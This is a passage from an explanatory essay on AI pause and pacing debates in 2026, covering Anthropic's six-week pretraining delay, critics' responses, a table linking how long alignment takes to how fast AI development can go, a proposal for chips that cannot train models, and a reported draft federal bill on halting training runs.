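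Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his first essay on pacing, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that September. He called for slowing frontier development until developers could credibly control their models' behaviour, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to set common safety standards through a new organisation, and democratic countries to cooperate with one another and with China. The Tribune welcomed the call but said the proposals lacked detail. It asked who would choose the evaluators and whether antitrust law would let competitors agree to slow down, and it objected to companies deciding how much risk everyone else should accept.

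Gary Marcus, who had signed FLI's letter in 2023, complained in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss the "option" of slowing or stopping but was unlikely ever to take it. Meanwhile, he wrote, Anthropic continued to race and blamed less cautious rivals.

Anthropic then took a small step of this kind. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights, and that no incident had forced the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months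 apart.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued during the pause, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay. He promised to extend the pause if security had not improved enough by January.

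This partly resembles Irving's pause, because a leading lab stopped a major training run without waiting for its rivals and moved staff to safety work. But Anthropic did not make the length of its delay depend on whether others followed, so it gave them no particular reason to. The delay is also less than a quarter as long as the pause FLI requested in 2023. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would still allow superintelligence, which is what MIRI most wants to prevent.

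### Whether a slower race would be safer

Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Fear of authoritarian states is an objection to a unilateral pause, but not to a worldwide halt that China observed. The other objections apply to any pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not. Mowshowitz found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't.

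Soon after the September essay, Miotti of ControlAI criticized pacing as too weak, writing that simply slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that governments had to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. In an article for Persuasion in June, he had argued that even if a brilliant scientist found a way to control superintelligence, only government intervention could stop another company or country from rushing ahead without that method.

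A slowdown can help if researchers need the extra time and use it. How much it helps depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose that developers would reach superintelligence in three years at the present speed, and that alignment work continues at full speed throughout.

| Years needed for alignment | Speed of AI development that would leave enough time |
|---|---|
| 3 | Present speed |
| 6 | Half the present speed |
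| 15 | One-fifth |
| 30 | One-tenth |

Someone who expects alignment to take six years could reasonably choose to slow AI development rather than stop it. But Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that alignment might easily take thirty years. Slowing the race to a tenth of its present speed would hardly differ from halting it. Lifland also expects that a slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He criticises Amodei for apparently thinking that the United States could make the risk very small without an international agreement.

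Miotti's objection is strongest at the end of the period. If three years become six and alignment still isn't solved, a slower race leads to the same result unless someone has the authority to stop it. But pacing could also make up for a weakness in his own plan, which would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. Officials would have a better chance of recognising forbidden work in time if the technology advanced more slowly.

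He also warned in Persuasion that better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence too cheap to monitor within a few years. A slowdown that covered only large training runs would let this problem grow. To address the hardware part of it, more than two dozen researchers from universities and other institutions proposed in early October that factories switch for about ten years to chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, described the plan to Nautilus as a "hardwired" pause. It would make a joint promise easier to believe, because a country couldn't cheat simply by using its new chips for training. Governments would still have to deal with the training chips already in data centres and with research into better algorithms.

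A government that preferred to pace AI and stop it later would need the legal power to do so. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would make this power very hard to use. To halt a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince one federal court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent, explain how and when it could happen, and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew the order. MIRI, by contrast, would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to resume. Anthropic's draft would also take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model, whereas Amodei argued in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

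Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI through regulation when Nautilus published its interview. Outside evaluators have also had trouble checking whether the companies are restraining themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz reported in December that the companies were withholding some of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.
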